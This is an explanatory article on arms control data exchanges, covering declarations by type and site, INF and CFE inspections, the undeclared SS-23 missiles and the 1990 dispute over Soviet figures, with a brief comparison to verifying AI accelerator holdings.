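# Data Exchanges of Holdings by Type and Location, from Cold War Arms Control to AI Accelerators

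## What a data exchange lists and why

In an arms control data exchange, each party to a treaty gives the others, on fixed dates, a list of what it holds. This list is called a declaration, and the party that provides it is responsible for its accuracy. It covers treaty-limited items, which are weapons or equipment that count against the treaty's limits, such as tanks or missiles and their launchers. A detailed declaration gives the type and number of these items at every place where the state keeps them. The other parties then send inspectors to some of those places to count the items.

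The practice developed through the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990, after earlier talks had stalled over disputed totals. START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and its successor New START, which expired in February 2026, extended it.

Inspectors of civilian nuclear material work in much the same way. In *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons*, Carlson finds that all the existing systems follow one model, which combines a treaty, declarations and inspections.

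### From the first list to the next inspection

A treaty that requires reductions needs a starting count. In *Stockpile declarations* (2003), the arms control scholar Steve Fetter therefore starts the process with a declaration of the number and location of all treaty-limited items. This is a baseline declaration, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* defines as an initial statement of quantities against which the parties can compare later information.

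Soon after the treaty takes effect, inspectors carry out baseline inspections. They visit the declared sites (the places that a party has listed as holding treaty-limited items, and that the others may visit) and compare the entries with what they find there. Under START, each side could make one baseline inspection of each declared facility, between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect.

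The list becomes outdated as armed forces move equipment, scrap it and buy more. Each party therefore provides a new list on a schedule, which was every six months under START. Between lists, it sends notifications of moves and other changes. Without them, an honest state could appear to be cheating. An inspector who finds 28 tanks where the last list showed 31 can conclude very little until she knows whether three of them left in the meantime.

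Further inspections run for the life of the treaty, usually at short notice and up to a yearly quota. The inspecting side picks the site. In the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a study written for the US Congress, these visits have a narrow purpose: inspectors confirm figures that the parties already have, and nobody expects them to work out the national total by adding up their visits. (Inspectors under START did pick up a good deal else along the way, about weapons and procedures that had no direct bearing on the limits.)

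Much of what the inspecting side knows beforehand comes from national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. A state uses these to check another state's declaration from outside, and would run them with or without a treaty. From 1972 on, treaties added a promise by each side not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to hide things from them in ways that impede verification. The Congressional Research Service treats national technical means as the foundation for data exchanges and inspections.

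The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), another study for Congress, compares monitoring to assembling a puzzle from many pieces. A cheat can hide some pieces and fake others, but the fakes have to keep fitting together. Each new declaration makes this harder, because it must be consistent with all the earlier ones and with whatever the other side observes by satellite.

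Most of these treaties set up a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties raise and settle questions about inspections and data, including figures that don't match. Many mismatches have ordinary causes. Fetter gives an example from the United States' own plutonium. The best estimate of the actual stock was 99.5 tonnes, but the records of everything added minus everything removed gave 102.3 tonnes. Nobody had evidence of loss or theft. Errors in measurement and record keeping, together with poor estimates of reactor production and of plutonium lost in waste, could account for most or all of the 2.8-tonne difference. A government could have declared either figure in good faith and still been questioned about the other.

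Tanks are easier to count than plutonium, though they raise questions of definition, such as whether a hull with no turret counts. A commission is a good place to settle those. But the Congressional Research Service describes deciding whether a discrepancy amounts to a violation as a political judgment, which each government makes for itself on incomplete evidence. A government that receives a list does not have to accept it. According to the US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, a commentary on the START data base, a figure's presence in the data base did not generally mean that the other side agreed with it. So neither party could dismiss a later challenge by replying that the number was already settled.

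### Why the lists go down to type and site

Suppose a treaty allows country A 500 tanks, and A declares 500 but has 560. Country B's inspectors visit a depot and count 43. That count is equally consistent with a national total of 500, 560 or 5,000. No single visit can refute the declared total, because it doesn't specify how many tanks should be at any one depot. To test the total directly, B would have to count every tank in the country at once, with none moved during the count.

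Now suppose that A has to declare its tanks by type and site, and lists 31 Model X tanks at Depot 7. B's inspectors can check that entry in an hour. If they count 38, the declaration is wrong unless A can produce a notification showing that seven tanks have arrived since the list's date. Because the entries have to add up to the national total, an error in one also puts the total in doubt.

The type of equipment matters as well as the number. If a country listed only "43 tanks", it could swap a dozen old tanks for a dozen modern ones without changing the count. If it listed 31 of Model X and 12 of Model Y, inspectors would notice the swap.

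Listing by site also makes satellite photographs far more useful. If A has declared only a total of 500 tanks, a photograph of 20 in a forest clearing doesn't reveal a violation, because they could be among the 500. Once A has named every place where it keeps tanks, 20 of them anywhere else call for an explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service, any sign of START-limited items outside the declared facilities would have raised the question of a violation.

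Fetter arranges declarations of nuclear warheads in four levels of detail, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, from the body that advises the US government on science, has nearly the same four. Applied to the invented tanks, they look like this:

| Level of detail | A line in A's declaration | What it would take to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 500 tanks | A count of the whole country at one time |
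| Type | 340 of Model X, 160 of Model Y | The same count, model by model |
| Site | Depot 7: 31 of Model X, 12 of Model Y | One visit |
| Single item | Depot 7: Model X, serial number 20417 | One visit to read one plate, or a second tank with the same number |

Both works place the threshold for inspection at the third level, because inspectors have no local figure to check until a state lists its holdings by facility. The fourth level requires a unique identifier, a serial number or mark that lets the parties follow one item from list to list. This prevents a state from showing inspectors the same tank at two depots, which the third level leaves possible. The National Academies also judge bare totals much easier to falsify than itemized lists.

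B does not have to check every line. If A has $N$ depots, of which $M$ hold more than the list gives, and B visits $n$ of them at random, the chance that B hits at least one false entry is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-M}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If A has 20 depots and keeps its 60 extra tanks at four of them, five random visits give B a 72 percent chance of finding a false entry. Five more visits the next year, again chosen at random from all 20 depots, raise the chance to about 92 percent. The National Academies run the same calculation for 500 missiles with four declared warheads each, 100 of which secretly carry eight. Ten inspections a year would have a 90 percent chance of exposing the fraud in the first year and a 99 percent chance by the end of the second. If only 50 missiles secretly carried eight warheads, the first-year chance would be 65 percent.

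These are the chances of catching a cheat if there is one. How much a clean result should reassure B depends on how suspicious B was beforehand. In the missile example, a government that initially thinks the fraud is 10 percent likely should lower its estimate to about 1 percent after ten inspections find nothing.

A state might object to this much detail because a list of where its weapons are can also serve as a list of targets. Fetter thought a state should put off declaring warheads by location until it was confident its forces could survive a first strike, and in 2003 he named China as a state with reason to worry.

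The National Academies describe a partial solution, in which A commits to its list without revealing it. A writes a record of each weapon's serial number, type and location, and adds random characters so that nobody can guess the contents. It runs each record through a public mathematical procedure that produces a short digital fingerprint, and gives B only the fingerprints. Later, B picks a fingerprint, A reveals the record behind it, and B runs the same procedure on that record. If the fingerprints match, A cannot have changed the record since the exchange, and inspectors can check whether the weapon is at the listed location. By sampling records this way, B can gain confidence in the whole list while most of it stays secret.

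### Correctness and completeness

All of the arithmetic above has a gap in it. It assumes that A keeps its extra tanks at depots on the list.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, calls a declaration "correct" if what it lists is true, and "complete" if it lists everything it should. A declaration can be correct but incomplete. If A parks its 60 extra tanks in a disused mine and leaves the mine off the list, B's inspectors could visit all 20 listed depots, find every figure exact, and still not learn about the 60 tanks.

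For about two decades before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated, in practice, on declared material at declared facilities. That year they uncovered a nuclear weapons program that Iraq had never declared. Over the next two years, the agency's governing bodies affirmed that it had both the right and the duty to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

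Visits to declared sites mainly test correctness, but they also put some indirect pressure on a state that wants to hide holdings. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that if inspections are frequent and thorough enough, a cheating state has to move its illegal weapons off site, where they need separate storage and maintenance. The more of this infrastructure the state builds, the more there is for satellites to find. This is a real deterrent for missiles that need launchers and trained crews, but probably a weaker one for items that can be stored with little upkeep.

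For the rest, states have relied largely on intelligence, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, sometimes combined with a right to challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one side visits a place the host has not declared because it suspects that something is there. The Office of Technology Assessment judged an unlimited right to inspect anywhere at any time impractical, since Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. It thought that preparing some tens of American sites for possible visits might cost a few hundred million dollars, and that preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions.

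Completeness is a much bigger problem for small items than for large ones. Fetter points out that the US–Russian nuclear treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers rather than warheads, partly because warheads are harder to count and far easier to hide.

### Accelerators and data centers

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Manufacturers mount several of them, often eight, in a networked computer called a server. Operators stack servers in tall metal cabinets called racks, and a data center is a building full of racks with the power and cooling to run them. People compare accelerators to treaty-limited items because developing the most advanced AI takes thousands of these chips working together for months, and because the chips are physical objects that come in distinct models and sit in large numbers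 at particular sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of an AI agreement into two questions, which are close to those of correctness and completeness. The first is whether the declared uses of computing power are what the declarant claims. The second is whether there are undeclared uses, either in known data centers, in hidden ones or on large scattered collections of chips. The comparison with treaty-limited items is imperfect because a person can carry an accelerator in one hand, which makes it more like a warhead than a missile in portability, although several thousand of them at work need a lot of electricity and are much harder to hide. The same accelerator can also do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next, so an inspector cannot tell what its owner is using it for by counting it and reading its serial number.

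## From disputed totals to lists by site, 1973–1991

### The Vienna troop talks

In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on cutting their forces in central Europe. Western governments called them the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks. The talks covered troops in West Germany and the Benelux countries on one side, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. NATO wanted each alliance to reduce to about 700,000 ground troops there. The Pact preferred cuts of similar size on both sides, which would have kept the existing balance, though it was unclear what that balance was.

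For more than two years, only NATO had presented figures. In June 1976 the Pact presented its own count of 805,000 ground troops, or 987,300 men including air forces. NATO put the Pact's ground troops at about 962,000, some 157,000 more.

The gap mattered because it determined how many troops the Pact would have to withdraw. NATO had roughly 790,000 ground troops in the area, so a ceiling of 700,000 would have required it to withdraw about 90,000. The Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 by its own count, but 262,000 by NATO's. NATO therefore insisted that the two sides agree on the starting numbers before anyone withdrew, but the Pact stood by its figures.

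Neither side could prove its case. Part of the gap probably came from differing definitions, since Eastern armies used men in uniform for construction and other work that civilians did in the West. Satellites could find barracks but couldn't show how many beds were occupied. NATO based its estimate on intelligence about individual units and how fully the Pact manned them, but presenting that evidence would have exposed how NATO had obtained it. Later exchanges broke the figures down somewhat further, but never to named barracks where the other side could visit and count the troops.

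In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand for agreed data. It proposed a small first withdrawal of 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops, followed by a three-year freeze with detailed data and 30 inspections a year. The Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks closed in February 1989 without an agreement. The data dispute was one reason. Another was that for long stretches neither alliance was in much of a hurry, and NATO governments had gone to Vienna partly to head off pressure in the US Congress to bring American troops home. But as long as NATO required an agreed total that nobody could check, the talks had little chance of producing a treaty.

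### Totals without sites: 1979 and 1989

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, came with an agreed data base. Each side gave its totals for only ten categories of long-range weapons, including launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles (1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet), launchers for submarine missiles (656 and 950) and heavy bombers (573 and 156). In the first round of talks, the Soviet delegation had given no figures for its own forces and had worked from American ones, so giving even ten numbers was a considerable concession. The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov reportedly told an American counterpart that the exchange had repealed 400 years of Russian history.

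The SALT II data base named no sites. This was less of a problem than in Vienna, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines fairly well, and the treaty provided for no inspectors who might have used a list of sites. The US Senate never voted on the treaty, and the regular updates it provided for never began.

Ten years later the Warsaw Pact published another set of totals. On January 30, 1989, its defense ministers released figures for both alliances' forces across the whole of Europe, two months after NATO had released its own estimates. The two sets were far apart:

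| | NATO's count: Pact | NATO's count: NATO | Pact's count: Pact | Pact's count: NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,876 | 7,130 |

NATO objected that the Pact had chosen counting rules that made the two sides look more equal than they were. The Pact's figures for NATO included light tanks, stored equipment and small mortars, as well as naval aircraft, which the coming negotiations would exclude. Yet the Pact also reported about 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO had attributed to it. Both alliances may have counted honestly under their own rules, but without lists by model and place, it was hard to convert one count into the other. In the CFE Treaty talks, which opened that March, the negotiators settled definitions and limits first and left the exchange of data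 to the day of signature.

### The INF Memorandum

By then the United States and the Soviet Union had a working example of a detailed list. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A separate document, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (available from the Federation of American Scientists), lists what each side held on November 1, 1987.

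The Memorandum starts with definitions of the kinds of places where missiles or launchers might be, such as storage, repair and training facilities. National totals follow, and after them the list of bases. Each entry gives the base's position to the nearest second of latitude and longitude, which is precise to within about 30 meters, followed by the number of missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment. Here are two of the entries:

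| | Greenham Common, England | Rechitsa, Soviet Belorussia |
|---|---|---|
| Missile type | BGM-109G (US cruise missile) | SS-20 (Soviet ballistic missile) |
| Position | 51°22′35″ N, 1°18′12″ W | 52°11′58″ N, 30°07′11″ E |
| Missiles | 101, including 5 spares | 6 |
| Launchers | 29, including 5 spares | 6 |
| Support structures and equipment | 7 training launch canisters, no training missiles | 6 launch canisters, 6 fixed launcher structures, no transporter vehicles, no training missiles |

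A reader can check some of these numbers against each other. The Memorandum's technical pages list a maximum of four missiles per BGM-109G launcher. Excluding spares, Greenham Common had 24 launchers, which could carry 96 missiles. The five spare missiles bring the total to 101.

Because the SS-20 launchers were mobile, the Rechitsa entry also gives the corners of a deployment area in which they could operate away from the base.

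Factories, depots, repair shops, test ranges and training schools are listed after the bases. The largest Soviet stock of SS-20s away from the bases was 144, at a depot at Kolosovo. The Votkinsk factory in the Urals had 36 "in various stages of manufacture". A side that had no facility of a given kind for a missile had to enter "NONE". These entries were useful too, because a storage depot found later would have contradicted a written statement.

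Each side attached diagrams showing the boundaries of every base and of the support facilities the two had agreed on. Inspectors could go anywhere inside those boundaries. The two sides also exchanged photographs of each type of missile and launcher, with its length, diameter and weight, so that an inspector who had never seen an SS-20 could recognize one.

The treaty required an update within 30 days of taking effect and another every six months. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, between updates a party had to announce planned eliminations 30 days ahead and report the movement of a missile or launcher within 48 hours after it was completed.

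The Memorandum also dealt with the problem that had held up the Vienna talks. By signing it, each government accepted the categories and the inclusion of the figures, but acknowledged that it was "responsible for the accuracy of only its own data" (Federation of American Scientists text). The treaty could therefore go ahead without either government vouching for the other's count.

This was easier for the INF negotiators than it would have been in Vienna, because a treaty that abolishes a class of weapons depends much less on the starting count than one that sets a ceiling above zero. The starting number did not determine how many missiles each side could keep. Once the deadline for destruction had passed, a single missile of that class in either country's hands would be a violation.

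### Errors in the lists

The first discrepancies emerged before any inspector had traveled. In May 1988 the two governments exchanged pages of corrections, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces. An agreed minute of May 12 recorded one of the changes and several points of interpretation. Exchanges of notes signed on May 21 corrected the site diagrams and technical errors. The governments then agreed that all these documents had the same force as the treaty.

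Adding up the figures could have exposed one of the mistakes. The Memorandum's figures for launchers at American bases added up to 224, but it gave the total as 214. The corrections reduced the number at Wueschheim, in West Germany, from 31 to 21, which made the sum match the stated total.

The United States originally listed 169 Pershing IA missiles at a depot in Pueblo, Colorado, and one in transit. The corrected list had 162 at Pueblo, eight at a factory in Texas and none in transit. Both lists total 170, so a treaty that required only a national total would not have revealed the error. Soviet inspectors using the original list would have found seven fewer missiles at Pueblo than it showed.

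Other corrections concerned places and sizes. The United States had listed a launcher factory in Maryland about 30 kilometers too far north, and the Soviet Union had listed a plant in Volgograd about 7 kilometers from its true location. The Soviet side also corrected the stated length of its SS-23 missile stage from 5.17 to 4.56 meters. Such measurements mattered because inspectors could look inside a container only if it was large enough to hold a declared item.

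The first update, which took the count to June 1988, changed more. The number of Soviet sites fell from 133 to 130, and Richter attributes such changes to double counting of facilities that shared a location. The Soviet missile total rose only from 1,836 to 1,846, but the counts of individual types changed by larger amounts. The Soviet Union now listed 21 fewer SS-4s, eight fewer SS-12s and 39 more SS-23s, up from 200 to 239. Richter does not explain the increase in SS-23s, but new missiles could account for some of it, since production remained legal until the treaty took effect.

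### The baseline inspections of 1988

Baseline inspections ran from July 1 to August 29, 1988. Joseph Harahan, the historian of the new US inspection agency, reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that the updated lists contained 5,439 treaty-limited items on the Soviet side and 2,332 on the American side. Those figures include missiles, launchers and support equipment.

The procedure gave the host little time to rearrange a site. An inspecting team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead, without saying which site it would inspect. It named the site no sooner than four hours after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

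The first American team, under Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps, chose Rechitsa. It started work at about four in the morning on July 2. The base commander briefed the team for about an hour, with a diagram showing where the missiles, launchers and other equipment were. The team then inspected the whole site. It was allowed 24 hours but finished in about eight.

At the end, Kelley and the leader of his Soviet escorts signed a report in English and Russian that recorded what the team had counted. The report had to be factual. Inspectors could note an ambiguity, and the host had to try to clear it up or photograph the object, but neither team had the authority to judge whether the other country was complying.

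American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 of the 130 Soviet sites, all except Votkinsk, where a different kind of inspection was beginning. (Richter gives 129 inspections, apparently counting each site separately.) Soviet teams made 31 inspections. An American and a Soviet team also measured and weighed one randomly chosen example of each type of missile, launcher and associated equipment. Later inspectors compared what they found with these results.

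Richter concludes that the inspections generally confirmed the data. Inspectors recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the 7,771 on the two lists. Harahan doesn't explain the difference, but it may have innocent explanations. The American teams skipped Votkinsk, which had listed 36 missiles and 36 canisters the previous November, and the Soviet Union began destroying missiles in July, while the counting was still under way. Neither Harahan nor Richter mentions a dispute over the counts at any site.

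These results are good evidence that the lists were correct, but much weaker evidence that they were complete. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who directed the US agency, acknowledged this in an interview that September, saying that the inspections gave the United States more confidence about particular sites, but "it's not an anytime/anywhere regime".

### Watching the factory gates

An undeclared new missile would have made any list incomplete, so the treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one factory in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the factory.

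Soviet negotiators designated Votkinsk as the plant that American inspectors would monitor. It had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters, and left the plant on similar railcars. The SS-25 had a slightly longer second stage and an additional third stage. An SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister would have been very hard to spot from outside.

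The inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and use X-ray equipment to see into a canister. Eight times a year they could also have a canister of their choice opened, so the plant's managers could not know in advance which shipments would go unopened.

The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The plant still made other rocket motors, and according to Harahan, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet team had the right to stop, measure and weigh any large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage. The United States had no comparable missile in production, and Harahan attributes the choice of an American plant to reciprocity.

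The monitoring at Votkinsk led to the most serious dispute over inspections in the treaty's first year. In early 1989 Soviet officials raised concerns about the American X-ray system, including its safety and the storage of images on magnetic tape. In March they refused to let it scan three railcars carrying missile stages, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready for use. The American team could inspect the cars only by eye and by hand. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of meetings they agreed on technical and operating procedures that met the Soviet concerns without changing the treaty, and the system went into operation. In December 1989 a further agreement standardized the equipment each side could use at the gates.

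Portal monitoring covers only what leaves a factory after the inspectors arrive, so it could not account for missiles that had left years earlier.

### The missiles on nobody's list

In *The SS-23 Issue*, the American congressman Henry Hyde (1990) recalled that the Soviet Union had declared in October 1989 that it had finished destroying its SS-23s. Soon afterwards, he wrote, East Germany announced that it was destroying some combat-ready SS-23s of its own.

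East Germany's new reformist government had disclosed the missiles in February 1990. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, with 24 in each country, and dates the Soviet transfers to two years before the treaty was signed. Together with the 239 on the updated Soviet list, that makes 311 missiles, nearly a quarter of which had not appeared on any list.

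The Memorandum listed SS-23s in East Germany, six at Weissenfels and 47 at Jena-Forst, but those belonged to Soviet forces. Its categories did not cover the East German army's own missiles. American inspectors had been in East Germany in the summer of 1988, but they had no right to visit an East German base that the Soviet Union had not declared. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), American satellites spotted some of the East German army's missiles, but only after the East Germans had disclosed them.

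In March, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Bush administration had asked Moscow how the missiles had got there and why it had not disclosed them in the data exchange. The Soviet government replied that it had handed them over before signing the treaty. It argued that because the missiles were no longer Soviet and their owners were not parties to the treaty, it had no legal duty to destroy them or even to report what had become of them. Officials in Washington thought this explanation was probably accurate but not good enough.

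The Soviet reply was fairly strong on the text alone. The treaty covered American and Soviet missiles, and the Memorandum described what the two countries held on a date after these 72 had changed hands. But in 1987 the Soviet Union had insisted on the elimination of West Germany's American-made Pershing IAs, and the treaty could be concluded only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them. American officials pointed to this episode when they accused Moscow of bad faith. The Soviet Union had argued so hard about one ally's missiles that it had every reason to mention that three of its own allies had some.

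In April, unnamed Soviet officials told reporters in Washington that the people who transferred the missiles had not reported the transfer, and that the East German disclosure had surprised Moscow. A senior American official accepted that the Soviet government "as a whole" had not acted in bad faith and called the problem solved. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times objected that this let a government off for what its own parts had done. The objection is serious because a declaration is of little use if the state that signs it can later blame an official who failed to pass on the facts. Still, the Soviet explanation is not absurd, since a large military bureaucracy can lose track of its own transfers. Outsiders had no way to tell a failure of record keeping from a decision to say nothing.

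The formal American position, according to the Arms Control Association, was still that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, because the two sides had meant every SS-23 to be declared and destroyed. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department paper, Ford (2020) wrote that the US government's 1991 report on arms control compliance listed the transfers as a concern. Ford, an assistant secretary of state who was otherwise severe about the Soviet and Russian record, counted the matter among the early INF problems that the two sides eventually resolved.

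Eliminating the undeclared SS-23 missiles took longer than eliminating the declared missiles. By the end of May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated all 2,692 declared missiles, with inspectors watching. For the undeclared ones, the United States had to persuade each owner separately. It first secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Germany destroyed the last of the East German missiles in November 1991, and the Czech Republic finished in 1996. Slovakia and Bulgaria resisted until 2000 and 2002, citing cost, the environment and national security. INF inspectors had no role in eliminating the undeclared missiles, and the treaty's inspections had ended more than a year before Bulgaria destroyed its last SS-23.

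## The European arms lists of 1990 and the dispute over Soviet figures

On November 19, 1990, the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in Paris. It limited each alliance's heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and it borrowed the INF Treaty's method of listing equipment by type and place. The starting count mattered much more than it had under the INF Treaty, which banned all the missiles it covered, because each state now had to eliminate only the weapons it held above its limit. The Soviet Union could keep 13,150 tanks in the area, so each tank above that number that it could leave off its list meant one fewer to destroy.

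### The five categories

The treaty covered five categories of equipment. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the report that went to the US Senate before its vote, sets them out with their ceilings:

| Category | What counted | Ceiling for each alliance | Soviet maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Tracked, at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of 75 mm or more that can turn full circle | 20,000 | 13,150 |
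| Armored combat vehicles | Armored troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles with a cannon of 20 mm or more, and some light tanks | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 20,000 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | Planes armed to attack targets, and the reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions of those planes | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters equipped to fire guided weapons | 2,000 | 1,500 |

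The thresholds settled a dispute arising from the totals that the two alliances had published in 1988 and 1989. In *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Koulik and Kokoski (1991) explain that NATO had counted artillery from 100 mm upward, while the Warsaw Pact had started at 75 mm, and at 50 mm for mortars. The negotiators also listed every existing type in a separate protocol, including 24 types of tank and about 100 of artillery, and the parties had to supply photographs. In April 1990 the negotiators tested the artillery definition in an informal data exchange and found no discrepancies. They agreed on the other definitions too late for a similar test.

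Some vehicles were still hard to classify. The Soviet MT-LB could tow a gun or carry a squad of infantry. Under the treaty, it no longer counted as a troop carrier once workers had removed the seats along the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor, but it looked the same from outside. The treaty called such vehicles "look-alikes". It did not limit their numbers, but it required states to list them so that an inspector facing a row of 40 MT-LBs would know how many were supposed to have seats.

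### What each state had to list

The treaty's *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (1990) first required each state to name its army and air force units, down to brigades, regiments and independent battalions, and the headquarters each one reported to. Each state then had to give its total holdings by category and type, with separate figures for tanks, armored vehicles and artillery in each of the treaty's geographic zones.

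The most detailed part covers individual units. For every unit with limited equipment, the state gave its name, its peacetime location with coordinates, and the number of items of each type. The *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* prescribes the charts. Here are the columns of Chart IIIA, filled in for an invented tank regiment:

| Column | Heading | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
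| (a) | Line number | 47 |
| (b) | Formation or unit record number | 0312 |
| (c) | Designation of formation or unit | 12th Tank Regiment |
| (d) | Peacetime location | Town name, 52°14′10″ N, 23°40′30″ E |
| (e) | Not used | |
| (f) | Battle tanks | 62 T-72, 31 T-64 |
| (g) | Armored combat vehicles | 38 BMP-1 (fighting vehicles), 12 BTR-60 (troop carriers) |
| (h) | Look-alikes | 6 MT-LB-AT |
| (i) | Artillery | 18 howitzers of one named type |
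| (j) | Armored vehicles that carry and lay bridges | 3 |
| (k) | Attack helicopters | 0 |
| (l) | Combat support helicopters | 0 |
| (m) | Unarmed transport helicopters | 0 |

The charts can be checked against one another. A unit keeps its record number in every chart and every later exchange, so a reader can trace one regiment across charts and years. A division's total has to equal the combined holdings of its regiments and battalions. The coordinates are accurate to ten seconds, or about 300 meters, which is coarser than in the INF Memorandum but good enough to find a barracks.

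The CFE lists break down holdings by type and site, the third of Fetter's levels of detail, but do not list individual items or their serial numbers. Inspectors could record serial numbers only where a state was destroying or converting equipment.

States also had to list treaty-limited equipment that belonged to no combat unit. They listed storage sites, repair units, training schools and airfields, again with coordinates and numbers by type. They also had to report equipment outside the regular armed forces, though in varying detail. They listed an interior ministry's tanks by site, but gave only regional totals for its armored troop carriers. For equipment in research and development, each state gave one national figure per category.

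The last large chart lists the declared sites, each with the airport, seaport or border crossing through which inspectors would enter the country. It also lists each site's objects of verification, which are roughly regiments, separately located battalions, depots and similar units that hold equipment limited by the treaty. One base could contain several objects. States had to number them in sequence, so the last number in the chart was the national total, which determined how many inspections the state had to accept.

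A state therefore had a reason to keep the number low, and the rules allowed it to count battalions within 15 kilometers of one another or of their headquarters as being in one place.

### When the lists were due

Each state handed over its first lists at signature, with figures as of that day. It then had 90 days to correct them, and the corrected figures replaced the originals as if the state had given them at the start. States submitted new lists 30 days after the treaty took effect and again after the 40 months allowed for reductions.

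Otherwise the exchange took place every year on December 15, with figures valid for January 1, so each list was a forecast of what units would hold 17 days later. An army that planned to move a battalion between those dates had to list it at its new base.

Between exchanges, a state had to announce permanent changes in its command structure 42 days ahead. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more from the last yearly list, the state had five days to report the new figure. If ten of the 93 tanks in the invented regiment above left, the other parties would hear about it within the week, but if nine left, they might not find out until the next December. The threshold meant that armies didn't have to report every trip to the repair shop, but also that each figure on the list could be slightly out of date.

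A state that had withdrawn all its equipment from a site had to keep listing the site for three years, as long as the armed forces still used it. Without this rule, a government could have emptied a depot before one exchange, dropped it from the list and quietly refilled it afterwards, when the other parties were paying it less attention.

### The first exchange

On November 18, 1990, the day before the signing, delegations stacked their books of data on tables in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna and collected everyone else's. Within days the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada had questions about the Soviet books.

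The Soviet Union had earlier given figures for its forces in the area in July 1988, and American estimates for that date roughly matched them. In November 1990 it listed less than half as much ground equipment. *Soviet Force Reductions*, a later part of the Senate committee's report, gives the explanations that Moscow offered over the following months, and most of them can be set against the fall:

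| | Tanks | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the area, July 1988 | 41,580 | 57,800 | 42,400 | 141,780 |
| Listed, November 1990 | 20,694 | 29,348 | 13,828 | 63,870 |
| Fall | 20,886 | 28,452 | 28,572 | 77,910 |
| Moved east of the Urals | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Reassigned to naval, rocket and civil defense forces | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |
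| Converted to look-alikes | 0 | 8,900 | 0 | 8,900 |
| Remainder | 3,553 | 208 | 2,492 | 6,253 |

(Some printed accounts put the fall in armored vehicles at 27,452 and the total at 76,910. Both are 1,000 too low, through a slip in subtraction.)

According to *Soviet Force Reductions*, the Soviet Union also said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 items from the area, which more than covers the remainder. The surplus of about 4,600 may be new equipment that reached the area in those two years, and some of the 10,900 may have been aircraft. The Soviet account was therefore reasonably consistent, but that by itself proves little about its accuracy, since the Soviet government had supplied nearly all the figures.

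American officials at first told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items, including at least 6,000 tanks and about 3,000 combat aircraft.

The Soviet list also had surprisingly few objects of verification. In October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other delegates to expect about 1,600 at signature and 1,500 after the reductions. The list had 895, and Koulik and Kokoski report that this rose to 910 after corrections. States had to accept one inspection for every five objects in the first 120 days, so the corrected figure meant 182 inspections of Soviet forces instead of about 320.

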